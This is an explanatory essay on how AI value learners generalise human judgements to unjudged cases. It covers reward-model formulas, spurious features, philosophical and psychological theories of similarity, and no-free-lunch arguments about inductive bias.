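# Choosing similarity metrics for generalising human values in AI value learning

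## How a value learner gets from judged cases to new ones

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI can act on it. People judge a limited number of cases, and a learning algorithm fits a function to those judgements. The function then scores any outcome the AI might bring about, including outcomes that nobody has judged. The score of a new case depends on which of the judged cases the algorithm treats as similar to it. AI alignment researchers have not settled whether people have to specify that measure of similarity or an algorithm can learn it from data.

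AI systems need to learn human values because nobody knows how to write them down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares the task with recognising cats in a video stream. Probably nobody can formally define how a cat looks, but engineers can train a system to find cats using labelled examples. Values might be learned the same way, with people labelling some outcomes as good or bad and the system adjusting its ratings of the rest. Other methods start from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the goal that would best explain what a person did. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most far-reaching version, in which an AI learns an explicit utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) from human behaviour and maximises it, aiming to do better for people than they could do for themselves.

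### From comparisons to scores

Current practice relies mostly on comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use a large collection of such picks to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and they then train a language model to produce answers with high numbers. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most preference tuning of language models uses reward models built on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at

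$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If one answer scores 1 point above another, annotators should prefer it about 73% of the time, and a 3-point gap raises that to about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these percentages. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. It raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly where the model scores the rejected answer higher.

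According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, that only the difference between two numbers affects the choice, and that it makes no difference which annotator is judging. Real preferences often violate these assumptions, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation whose score stands for whatever the annotators were responding to in the cases they saw. The formula also assumes that a preference depends only on the separate quality of each item, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out for models that judge generated pictures. This assumption makes the method useful for new cases because it lets a reward model score an item on its own.

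But the formula does not determine the score of an answer that annotators never compared. Suppose a developer kept the scores in a table with one row per answer. The comparisons would constrain only the rows of the answers that annotators had compared, and any other row could hold any number. A reward model avoids this problem because it computes the score from features of the answer. When training raises the score of one answer, the scores of answers with similar features rise too. Everything the model learns about unjudged answers comes from these shared features.

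### The value generalisation problem

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had the chance to show this, for instance by running away from one, so it doesn't appear in any record of his behaviour. To respect this value, an AI has to predict it from other things it knows about him.

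De Font-Reaulx defines a value as a pair $\langle o, v \rangle$ of an outcome and a number for how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it. The person's value function $V$ is the set of all such pairs, and the person communicates only a subset $S$ of them. Even if the AI's estimate $V'$ matches $V$ perfectly on $S$, this does not determine the value of any outcome outside $S$. He calls this the value generalisation problem. Value generalisation is the extension of learned values to cases for which no human judgement was given.

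Generalising a person's values to new cases is a separate problem from the better-known one of interpreting their behaviour correctly. A shopper who takes a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. Even if the AI resolved every such ambiguity, it would still have learned only the values the shopper had occasion to express.

Statistical prediction solves the problem in some cases. Spotify predicts fairly well whether a listener will like a band they have never heard, using correlations across millions of other listeners. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this approach extends much further. Many situations depend so heavily on one person's circumstances that data about other people is not a reliable guide. He also holds that a statistical method must fail for outcomes that have never occurred, such as a new technology or a novel catastrophe, because it has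 no precedents to generalise from. These limits matter more as AI systems become able to influence more outcomes. He proposes inferring values from the more basic values they serve.

His argument about precedents needs a qualification, because whether an outcome has a precedent depends on what counts as the same kind of thing. The scorpion in the bedroom has no precedent if only scorpions count, but it has many if the relevant kind is any small animal that can inject venom into a sleeper, such as a wasp or spider. Similarly, an unprecedented catastrophe would still kill people, and people have expressed views on that. A statistical learner can therefore make a prediction about almost any new case, once it has a measure of which old cases resemble it.

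### The same labels, opposite verdicts

A similarity metric is any rule, explicit or implicit, that says how alike two cases are for the purpose of carrying a judgement from one to the other. The word "metric" is loose here, since the rule need not satisfy the mathematical axioms of a distance. The simplest way to use one is the similarity-weighted average. To predict the value of a new case $p$ from judged cases $i$ with labels $y_i$, the learner computes

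$$\hat{y}_p = \frac{\sum_i s(i,p)\, y_i}{\sum_i s(i,p)}$$

where $s(i,p)$ is the similarity of case $i$ to the new one. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, in *Empirical Similarity*, derived this rule from axioms about how a person might rank possible estimates in the light of past cases. A homeowner who guesses the price of her house from the sale prices of others, giving more weight to the houses most like hers, is doing roughly this.

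Suppose an AI assistant has two labelled cases: reading a friend's diary unasked (−1) and reading the same friend's public blog (+1). The friend now asks the assistant to summarise some private messages. If the metric gives most weight to whether the material is private, the new case is very similar to the diary case and only slightly similar to the blog case, but if it gives most weight to whether the friend has consented, these similarities are reversed.

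| Metric gives most weight to | Similarity to the diary (−1) | Similarity to the blog (+1) | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.9 | 0.3 | (−0.9 + 0.3) / 1.2 = −0.5 |
| Consent | 0.2 | 0.8 | (−0.2 + 0.8) / 1.0 = +0.6 |

The labels are identical in both rows. An assistant using the privacy metric refuses to help, while one using the consent metric writes the summary. Most people would agree with the second assistant, but the two labels give no reason to prefer its answer.

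Dropping the metric does not avoid the need to judge similarity. If every judged case counts as equally similar, the formula returns the plain average of the labels, which here is 0. If only identical cases count, neither the diary nor the blog qualifies and the formula has nothing to average. In *Second-Order Induction*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) predict outcomes coded 0 or 1 and use 0.5 when this happens, which favours neither outcome. Any learner that reaches a verdict on the messages is using some measure of similarity between these two extremes.

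In machine learning, an inductive bias is anything that makes a learner settle on one rule over another when both fit its data equally well. The standard definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote from a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. "Avoid private material" and "avoid material you have no permission to read" both fit the two labels perfectly, so the learner's bias determines which one it ends up with. The bias may lie in the vocabulary, since a learner whose descriptions of cases leave out consent cannot form the second rule. It may also lie in the search, if the learner stops at the first rule that fits.

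Some biases lead a learner to use features that do not belong in the metric. Suppose the diary was on paper, while the blog and the messages are both on a screen. A learner that weighs the medium will approve of the summary because of a spurious feature, one that goes with approval in the training data but is not what people care about. Soares retells a parable about a classifier meant to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one. The classifier did well on photographs held back from training, because these came from the same two days, but it failed on new ones because it had learned to detect brightness. Soares worries that a training set for value learning might contain happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, but no human-shaped machines that imitate happiness, because nobody thought to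 include them.

Spurious features are common in reward models. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites evidence that these models often favour longer answers even when the extra length does not help, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that agreement with the user's existing beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) planted a spurious feature deliberately, adding a flattering opening phrase to preferred answers with 80% probability and to rejected answers with 20% probability. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in both, so it could not help a reward model tell them apart.

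This experiment is a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a learner was trained on and those it meets in use. In practice, several things usually shift together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preference datasets other than the ones they learned from. The datasets differ in their prompts, the style of the answers and the policy annotators used to choose between them. Performance drops, but because all of these vary at once, the test cannot show which difference caused the drop. The similarity-weighted average has a further weakness, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the similarities. It gives −0.5 for similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, and also for 0.009 and 0.003. A case that resembles nothing in the training data therefore gets a verdict as firm as any other, unless the designer adds a separate check on the size of the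 similarities.

### Where a metric can sit

In some systems the metric is an explicit formula. Statisticians call a function that scores the similarity of each pair of cases a kernel, and Gilboa and colleagues regard the choice between "similarity" and "kernel" as only a matter of interpretation. *Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality* (Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann, 2008) connects kernels with psychologists' models of how alike two things seem to people. Bıyık (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used a kernel to teach robots from human comparisons of movements. The method, a Gaussian process, treats the unknown rewards as random quantities and uses the kernel to set how strongly the rewards of two movements vary together. When a person prefers one movement, the estimated rewards of similar movements rise too. Bıyık's longer account,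 *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), describes the kernel as a variant of the radial basis function, whose standard form is $e^{-\vartheta \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}$. In this form, similarity falls smoothly with distance, at a rate set by $\vartheta$.

A distance needs something to measure, and often that is a list of features with a weight for each. Gilboa and colleagues use

$$d_w(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j (x_j - x'_j)^2}, \qquad s = e^{-d_w}$$

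The diary example fits this form. Each case has two features, private (1 or 0) and consented to (1 or 0). The diary is (1, 0), the blog (0, 1) and the messages (1, 1), so the messages differ from the diary only in consent and from the blog only in privacy. With a weight of 1.45 on privacy and 0.01 on consent, the messages' similarity is about 0.9 to the diary and 0.3 to the blog. With weights of 0.05 and 2.59, it is about 0.2 to the diary and 0.8 to the blog. The two assistants therefore disagree only about the two weights, which a person could inspect and correct. However, someone must first have thought of consent as a feature.

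In a language model nobody draws up the list. The network turns each text into a long row of numbers, called an embedding or, more generally, a representation: the features or coordinates in which a learner encodes a case. The usual reward model, as Lambert describes it, takes the network's final internal state $h(x)$ for a prompt and answer and passes it through a single linear layer, so that the score is $w \cdot h(x)$ plus a constant. It follows that

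$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert$$

The learner must give similar scores to two answers whose encodings are close together, even if annotators might have thought the difference between them mattered. Distance between encodings therefore serves as the similarity metric, although the coordinates are not labelled "privacy" or "consent".

If developers train the whole network on the comparisons, and not just the last layer, the encodings also change during training. The final model then has no line of code or table of weights that can be identified as its metric, but it still generalises from judged cases to new ones. Researchers have to find out how by varying the inputs and watching the score, which reveals only the effects of the features they choose to vary. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* does this for answer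 length on mathematical problems. Scores from ordinary reward models varied widely with length and were markedly lower for long answers, while scores from a model designed to ignore length stayed nearly flat.

Any value learner raises the questions of where its similarity metric comes from and how to tell whether it is a good one. The metric could come from a designer who writes it down, from people who are asked how alike cases seem to them, from the labelled data, or from the way a network happens to generalise, which nobody chose with values in mind. Argenziano and Gilboa score a metric by hiding each judged case in turn, predicting its label from the others and adding up the squared errors. This test cannot distinguish the two metrics on the diary and the blog, because hiding one case leaves a single label to predict from, and every metric then produces the same error. One more label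 would distinguish them if it belonged to a case that was both private and consented to.

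## What it means for two cases to be similar

The two assistants in the diary example disagreed because they compared the same cases in different respects. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about whether similarity means anything before someone specifies those respects. If it does, a value learner could take similarity as given. Otherwise, whoever chooses the respects partly determines the verdict.

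### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) argued that merely saying that two things are similar conveys almost nothing. If sharing one property makes things similar, everything is similar to everything. If they have to share all their properties, no two things are similar. Goodman shows that counting shared properties doesn't help either, because every pair shares the same number. He treats a property as a class of things, so that having the property means belonging to the class. In a world of $n$ things, any two belong together to exactly $2^{n-2}$ classes. If the world held only a diary, a blog and a bundle of messages, each pair would share two properties: membership of the class of those two and of the class of all three. The ugly duckling theorem makes much the same point about features.

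Most of the classes that two things share are arbitrary, and one response is to ignore them. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* describes the philosopher David Lewis's view that only a sparse set of properties makes things similar. A raven and a writing desk both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but this doesn't make them at all alike. Lewis's restriction stops such classes from counting towards similarity, but it doesn't give a value learner all the properties it needs. Whether an act was done with permission often affects whether it is right, yet this is a poor candidate for a sparse property. The good candidates are properties like mass and electric charge, which hardly ever matter to whether an act is right.

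Goodman then tries weighing shared properties by importance, but finds that importance shifts with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in, a spectator may group the luggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers about destination and ownership. Similarly, if two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds red, the colourless pair look most alike. A thirsty person would group them differently after learning that one colourless liquid is hydrochloric acid and the red one is water with vegetable dye.

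Goodman argues that specifying how two things are similar does not make similarity a useful notion, because it makes the word "similar" redundant. Adding "relative to the platform" to "the train is moving" completes the statement. But adding "in being private" to "the two documents are similar" leaves a statement that means only that both are private. He concludes that "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled".

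Goodman applies the same reasoning to prediction, which is a value learner's task. Suppose a set of measurements falls on a straight line. A next point on the line would be like the earlier ones because it lies on that line, but a point anywhere else would also be like them because it lies on some curve that passes through them all. Goodman suspects that people's habits of prediction give rise to their standards of similarity, and not the other way round. Quine (1969) presented the opposite view as the intuitive one when discussing Goodman's artificial colour "grue", but he too doubted the scientific standing of a general notion of similarity.

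Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that things are similar only in particular respects, but deny that the choice of respects is arbitrary. They argue that the act of comparing two things selects the respects systematically. In one experiment, they showed 24 students pairs of drawings and asked what each pair shared and how it differed. One ambiguous shape had a protrusion at its right edge that could be seen as a fourth prong or as part of the base. Students tended to describe it as having three prongs when it appeared next to a plainly three-pronged shape, and four when it appeared next to a four-pronged one. Over the 17 ambiguous drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions agreed with the neighbouring drawing and 4.86 went against it. Four drawings with clear features produced the reverse pattern (6.25 versus 19.25), because students then mentioned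 whatever set the drawing apart from its neighbour.

The features people see in a thing depend partly on what they compare it with. The usual reward model scores each answer separately, so the features it detects in one answer cannot depend on the other answers.

Medin and colleagues also object to the claim that naming the respects makes similarity redundant. The claim is true of a single property, but most judgements of similarity combine many properties, and listing them doesn't show how they combine. Research on how people categorise things suggests that the effects of mismatches multiply, so if one mismatch cuts the similarity to a half and another cuts it to a third, both together cut it to a sixth. People also often call two things similar because they expect to find further likenesses that they can't yet name. For example, someone who meets an unfamiliar snake that resembles a rattlesnake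 is wise to keep away from it, even without knowing which shared property matters.

This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is empty, but it is about psychology. People can compare things systematically and still pick out respects that are useless for the purpose at hand. Medin and colleagues cite a study in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features and experts grouped them by the underlying principle. Both groups were systematic, but anyone who wanted to apply the solution of one problem to another would want the experts' similarities, and would have to know who the experts were.

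### Counting features for and against

The best-known formula for how people combine features comes from Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*. He represents each object by a set of features, $A$ for object $a$ and $B$ for object $b$, and sets the similarity of $a$ to $b$ at

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

The first term covers the features that both objects have, the second those that only $a$ has, and the third those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are non-negative weights. Tversky called this the contrast model.

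He designed it as an alternative to treating dissimilarity as a distance $\delta$. Any distance has to obey three axioms:

- Minimality: nothing is closer to an object than the object itself, and $\delta(a,a)$ is zero for every object.
- Symmetry: $\delta(a,b) = \delta(b,a)$.
- The triangle inequality: $\delta(a,b) + \delta(b,c) \ge \delta(a,c)$.

Tversky's main evidence is against symmetry. When he asked 69 Israeli students which phrase they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. In a separate test with 21 pairs of countries, students rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. The contrast model reproduces this if people focus on the subject of the sentence, so that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Suppose the shared features have a total weight of 5, North Korea's own features a weight of 1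 and China's a weight of 4, with $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. North Korea's similarity to China is then $5 - 0.8 - 0.8 = 3.4$, and China's similarity to North Korea is $5 - 3.2 - 0.2 = 1.6$.

Real asymmetries can be much smaller than in this example. In an experiment with letters flashed on a noisy screen, people wrongly judged two letters to be the same 17.1% of the time when the standard letter contained the other one, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the roles were reversed. Tversky regards symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings and objects only to treating it as a universal principle. His case against the triangle inequality is weaker, as he admits, because his example makes the axiom look implausible without refuting it. In that example, Jamaica was similar to Cuba because it was nearby, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics,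 but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all.

Similarity also depends on the other options available. Tversky asked one group which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, and 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. For another group he replaced Poland with Norway, and Sweden fell to 14% while Hungary rose to 60%. His explanation is that the first set suggests grouping Austria with Sweden, and the second suggests grouping it with Hungary. But much of Sweden's drop may have happened simply because Norway drew away people who would otherwise have chosen Sweden. Norway got 26%, so the two Scandinavian countries together got 40%, not far below Sweden's 49% alone. Similarly, Poland and Hungary together got 51% in the first group, against 60% for Hungary alone in the second. Across all 20 pairs of sets, the average shift was 9 percentage points, which is reliable but much smaller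 than in the Austrian case.

A designer who asks people how similar cases are may get a different metric from one who asks how different they are. When students compared West and East Germany with Ceylon and Nepal, 67% of one group chose the Germanys as the more similar pair, and 70% of another group chose them as the more different pair. Students knew more about the Germanys, so they could find more shared features and more distinguishing ones. They gave more weight to the shared features when asked about similarity and to the distinguishing ones when asked about difference.

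### Distance in a psychological space

The rival tradition still treats similarity as distance, placing each thing at a point in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, pitch or weight. Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces is a philosophical version of this view. He takes a natural concept to be a convex region of the space, so that anything between two instances of the concept is also an instance. If two shades both count as red, so does every shade between them. A space cannot represent a difference along a dimension it lacks, which is a problem when a concept gains a new dimension.

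Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed a law for how far a learned response carries over. If an animal or a person has learned a response to one stimulus, the probability of the same response to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance $d$ between them:

$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

Shepard derived the law from an assumption about what the learner is trying to find out. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarise it: the learner takes the first stimulus to lie in a "consequential" region, where everything has the same consequence, but does not know the region's location, size or shape. Suppose a bird finds that a berry of a certain shade is good to eat. Good berries occupy some interval of shades, of length $L$, that includes this one. If every position of the interval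 is equally likely, it also includes a shade at distance $d$ with probability $1 - d/L$, or zero if $d$ exceeds $L$. The bird doesn't know $L$, so its expectation is an average over possible lengths:

$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty \left(1 - \frac{d}{L}\right) p(L)\, dL$$

With $p(L) = \mu^2 L e^{-\mu L}$, this equals $e^{-\mu d}$. Other assumptions about $L$ give different curves, but they are also steep near the first berry and flatter further away.

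Similarity does not always fall exponentially with distance. In experiments on identifying and categorising stimuli, Nosofsky (1988) found that it followed a Gaussian curve, $e^{-d^2}$ in its simplest form. Kernels used in learning differ in the same way: Gilboa and colleagues use an exponential, and Bıyık uses a variant of the Gaussian. At a distance of 0.5, $e^{-d}$ is 0.61 and $e^{-d^2}$ is 0.78. At a distance of 2, $e^{-d}$ is 0.14 and $e^{-d^2}$ is 0.02. A learner with the Gaussian kernel is therefore more confident about near neighbours and gives less weight to distant cases.

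Neither curve helps with a case whose position in the space is unknown. Shepard constructs the space from data on generalisation, choosing distances so that one curve fits all the stimuli. His law therefore describes how similarity declines once the dimensions are chosen, but doesn't specify which dimensions a set of moral cases should have. Goodman had raised a related doubt about laboratory maps of the senses. He thought that such measurements create a standard of similarity at least as much as they discover one. For example, a scale of vibrations per second puts middle C closer to the D above it than to the C an octave up, but a listener may find the two Cs more alike.

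A geometric model can account for some of Tversky's findings if the weights on its dimensions can change. Jamaica is close to Cuba when geography has most of the weight, and Cuba was close to Russia when politics did. The triangle inequality constrains only distances measured with the same weights, so the example does not violate it. The order in which people name two countries might also change the weights, which would make similarity asymmetric. But the theory is then incomplete without an account of what sets the weights on each occasion, which was Goodman's original complaint.

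### Similarity as inference about rules

Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed in 2001 that a single calculation lies behind both traditions. They kept Shepard's idea of an unknown region but dropped the space. The region can be any set of cases that a learner considers possible, such as "even numbers" or "acts done without permission". Given that case $x$ has some property $C$, the probability that $y$ has it too is the total probability of all the hypotheses $h$ that cover both:

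$$P(y \in C \mid x) = \sum_{h \,\ni\, x,\,y} P(h \mid x), \qquad P(h \mid x) \propto P(x \mid h)\, P(h)$$

If someone picked $x$ at random from the cases that have the property, then $P(x \mid h) = 1/|h|$, where $|h|$ is the number of cases that hypothesis $h$ covers. An example therefore supports a narrow hypothesis more than a broad one if both cover it.

Suppose a person tells an AI assistant not to read a diary, and the assistant considers three rules that would explain why. The first forbids using private material, the second forbids using material without permission, and the third forbids only acts that do both. Among 100 possible acts, the rules forbid 40, 20 and 10 respectively. A friend's messages are private, but the friend has given permission to use them, so only the first rule forbids summarising them.

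| Rule that makes an act off limits | Acts covered | Probability after the diary, if all rules started equal | Probability after the diary, if the first rule started at 80% and the others at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The material is private | 40 | 14% | 57% |
| There is no permission | 20 | 29% | 14% |
| The material is private and there is no permission | 10 | 57% | 29% |

The chance that the summary is off limits is 14% in one column and 57% in the other, only because the starting probabilities differ. The result also depends on how the example was chosen. If the person had picked the diary case without regard to its verdict and then labelled it, the number of acts covered would not matter, and equal starting probabilities would give a 33% chance. Annotators who label whatever answers they receive are closer to this situation.

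When the hypotheses are intervals, the sum gives Shepard's curve. When each hypothesis is treated as a feature, the sum gives a version of Tversky's model, because the probability equals the weight of the features that $x$ and $y$ share divided by the weight of all the features of $x$. The probability is asymmetric because, of the features the two cases don't share, only those of $x$ lower it.

Gentner (2002), in *Exhuming similarity*, points out that the Bayesian model predicts the wrong asymmetry in similarity judgements. People find Nepal more similar to China than China to Nepal, which Tversky explained by giving more weight to the distinctive features of the first-named country. The Bayesian version gives those features no weight and counts only the distinctive features of the second country, so it predicts the reverse. A defender could say that people judge similarity by generalising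 in the opposite direction, but the theory itself doesn't include that assumption. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, concludes more modestly that the model unifies generalisation but not the varied notion of similarity, and should complement explanations by similarity instead of replacing them.

The objection matters little for value learning, because a value learner has to generalise correctly but doesn't need to reproduce how people talk about Nepal. Gentner's other complaint, that Bayesian theories don't explain where people get their hypotheses, is more serious here. In the table, someone had to think of permission before any rule could mention it and had to set the starting probabilities, and these choices replace the similarity metric.

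### Treating like cases alike

Law and ethics have a much older principle for carrying verdicts from one case to another, which is to treat like cases alike. The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that this principle has no content of its own. Burton's *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982) sets out the steps of Westen's argument. If the principle required people to be alike in every respect, it would never apply, and if likeness in any respect were enough, it would always apply. It must therefore concern people who are alike in a morally relevant respect. But we can't observe moral relevance as we observe height. Calling two people morally alike means applying a standard that prescribes the same treatment for both. That standard already settles how to treat each of them, so the demand to treat them alike adds nothing.

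The first steps of the argument repeat Goodman's dilemma that any two things share some properties but no two share all of them. The last step repeats his point that once we name the respect in which two things are similar, calling them similar adds nothing. In morals, though, choosing that respect is itself a value judgement. The argument applies to an AI that learns values as follows.

1. A value learner carries a verdict from a judged case to a new one to the extent that its similarity metric rates them as alike.
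2. Any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, so the metric has to select respects and weigh them.
3. The learner can rely on its verdicts matching the person's only if the metric favours the respects that bear on the verdict in that person's eyes.
4. Which respects bear on a verdict is part of what the person values.
5. So a learner needs some of the person's values before it can reliably extend the rest.

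The third premise uses the word "rely" because a metric based on a spurious feature can give the right answers by luck, as long as that feature goes along with the one that matters. The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Someone who says that whether one may read a letter depends on consent and not on the colour of the envelope has taken a moral position, even if hardly anybody would dispute it.

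One reply is that people can agree on which features matter and disagree only about how much. Tversky thought that students asked to compare the USA with the USSR would all consider politics, geography and culture, but might weigh them differently. Likewise, two people deciding whether to tell a family about a friend's drinking may both care about the friend's wishes and the danger, and still reach opposite conclusions. A designer could then write down the agreed features and fit the weights to each person's judgements. The argument's conclusion would still hold, but the only values needed in advance would be a list of features that most people accept.

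The reply works where such a list exists. It helps less in disputes about what belongs on the list, such as whether a stranger's nationality affects how much help one owes them, or whether an animal's species affects how much its pain counts. Leaving a feature off gives it a weight of zero, which is one of the positions in dispute, while including it leaves the weight open. A designer who wants to stay neutral therefore has reason to make the list long.

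People who agree on a list can also disagree about what its words cover. Burton replied to Westen that rules depend on judgements of likeness as much as equality depends on rules. Suppose one state makes it a crime to hang the Governor in effigy, and another makes it a crime to hang any person, including the Governor. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but neither act is plainly speech. A court has to decide whether hanging an effigy is more like making a speech against the Governor or killing somebody, and it can't tell from the text of the rule which aspect of the act to compare. Similarly, whether a half-sedated patient's nod counts as "consent" depends on how closely it resembles clear cases of agreement.

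Peters accepts that the traditional principle of equality is a tautology but finds a version that is not, in which one person's treatment is itself a reason to treat another person in the same situation the same way. Equality then has some force of its own, but it does not help a learner work out which people are in the same situation.

### Two comparisons involving consent

Suppose a person tells an AI that it is acceptable for a nurse to draw blood from a patient who has agreed to it. That approval should carry over to a man who drives his neighbour's car with her permission, but not to a nurse who draws blood from a patient who has refused. Yet the refused blood draw looks almost identical to the approved one, while the borrowed car looks nothing like it.

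We can use the contrast model to calculate how much weight consent needs for the approved blood draw to be more similar to the borrowed car than to the refused blood draw. In this example, each blood draw has four surface features (nurse, clinic, needle, blood) and the borrowed car has four others, each with a weight of 1. Agreement and refusal each have a weight of $w$, with $\theta = 1$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. The approved blood draw then has a similarity of $4 - w$ to the refused one and $w - 4$ to the borrowed car, so $w$ must be greater than 4.

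| Weight on consent ($w$) | Similarity to the refused blood draw | Similarity to the borrowed car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | 2 |

The car becomes the closer case only if consent outweighs all the surface features combined. If the description listed ten surface features on each side, the threshold would rise to 10. A learner that encodes cases in detail and weights every detail equally will therefore tend to approve of the refused blood draw.

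Raising $w$ for all cases would cause errors in some of them. Nobody needs a shopkeeper's consent to look in the shop window, so a person who looks in with permission and a person who looks in without it should get the same verdict. The version of the contrast model used here adds up the weights of separate features, and no single weight on consent can be right for both the needle case and the window case. A metric that handles both has to let the importance of consent depend on what is being done and to whom.

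People are fairly good at noticing this kind of structure when they can see both cases. Gentner asked 19 people which of two descriptions was more similar to "blacksmith repairing horseshoe". Fifteen chose "electrician repairing heater" over "blacksmith having lunch", matching the relation between person and object and ignoring the shared blacksmith. Consent is also a relation, between the person who acts and the person affected. But Gentner adds that surface features count for more than relations when people search their memory for a similar case. Someone who compares the blood draw with the borrowed car may see at once what they share, but might never have thought of the car without a prompt.

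## Can data alone decide which similarities matter?

A designer who does not know how much weight consent deserves might leave the question to the labels and hope that a learner will work it out from enough judged cases. A short argument suggests that this cannot work:

1. Any finite set of labels fits many rules that disagree about new cases.
2. Choosing among those rules amounts to choosing a similarity metric, because the choice settles which judged cases a new case belongs with.
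3. The labels cannot make the choice, since all of the rules fit them equally well.
4. So the metric has to come from somewhere other than the labels.

The further conclusion that a designer must write the metric down needs a separate argument.

The second premise is true almost by definition. Given any rule, we can call two cases similar whenever the rule gives them the same verdict, which produces a metric that reproduces the rule. But "metric" then covers every kind of inductive bias, so the argument shows at most that a learner needs some bias that its labels did not supply. It doesn't follow that anyone has to draw up a list of weighted features.

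### Rules that fit every label

Goodman's best-known illustration of the first premise is the colour "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and has been examined before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and has not been examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second rule predicts that emeralds first examined in 2030 will be blue.

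An obvious objection is that the definition of "grue" includes a date. Goodman answers that this depends on the language one starts from. The word "bleen" swaps the colours, covering blue things examined before 2030 and green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

A value learner faces a version of the same problem. The rule "follow the annotators' standards in every case that an annotator has labelled, and do the opposite in all others" fits any dataset, and further labels never count against it, because every label belongs to a labelled case. People reject this rule without consulting the data, so their reason does not come from the labels.

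Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem makes the problem one of counting. Like Goodman's argument about shared properties, it relies on any two of $n$ objects sharing $2^{n-2}$ properties, so with three birds, each pair shares two properties.

| Bird | Yellow | Hatched first |
|---|---|---|
| Older duckling | Yes | Yes |
| Younger duckling | Yes | No |
| Ugly duckling | No | No |

All three ducklings are in the brood. Apart from that, the two ordinary ducklings are both yellow, and the younger one and the ugly duckling both hatched later. The older one and the ugly duckling share the property of being "yellow if and only if it hatched first". Counting shared properties this way, the ugly duckling is as similar to each of the others as they are to one another.

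That last property looks contrived in the same way as "grue". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both examples. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson calls it absurd that all things should be equally alike and considers which assumption to give up. One option is to follow Lewis and count only a sparse set of properties. The list of properties that count would then be part of a value learner's metric.

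### Counting the ways to complete the labels

No-free-lunch theorems express the first premise mathematically. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal, which may be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Suppose someone has tasted six of the eight possible kinds of bowl. There are four possibilities for the other two, and the table shows how many mistakes two learners make in each.

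| Truth about the two untasted kinds | Learner that predicts "bad" for both | Learner that predicts "bad", then "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, good | 1 | 0 |
| Good, bad | 1 | 2 |
| Good, good | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other learner makes the same numbers of mistakes in a different order, whatever the six tasted bowls were like. The same arithmetic applies to acts described as private or public, permitted or not, and harmful or harmless.

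Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that, loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, as many possible truths favour the first on unseen cases as favour the second. This result also applies to cross-validation, which keeps whichever method best predicts hidden labels, as in Argenziano and Gilboa's test for similarity metrics. By Wolpert's count, choosing the metric that does worst on the test is as good a policy as choosing the one that does best.

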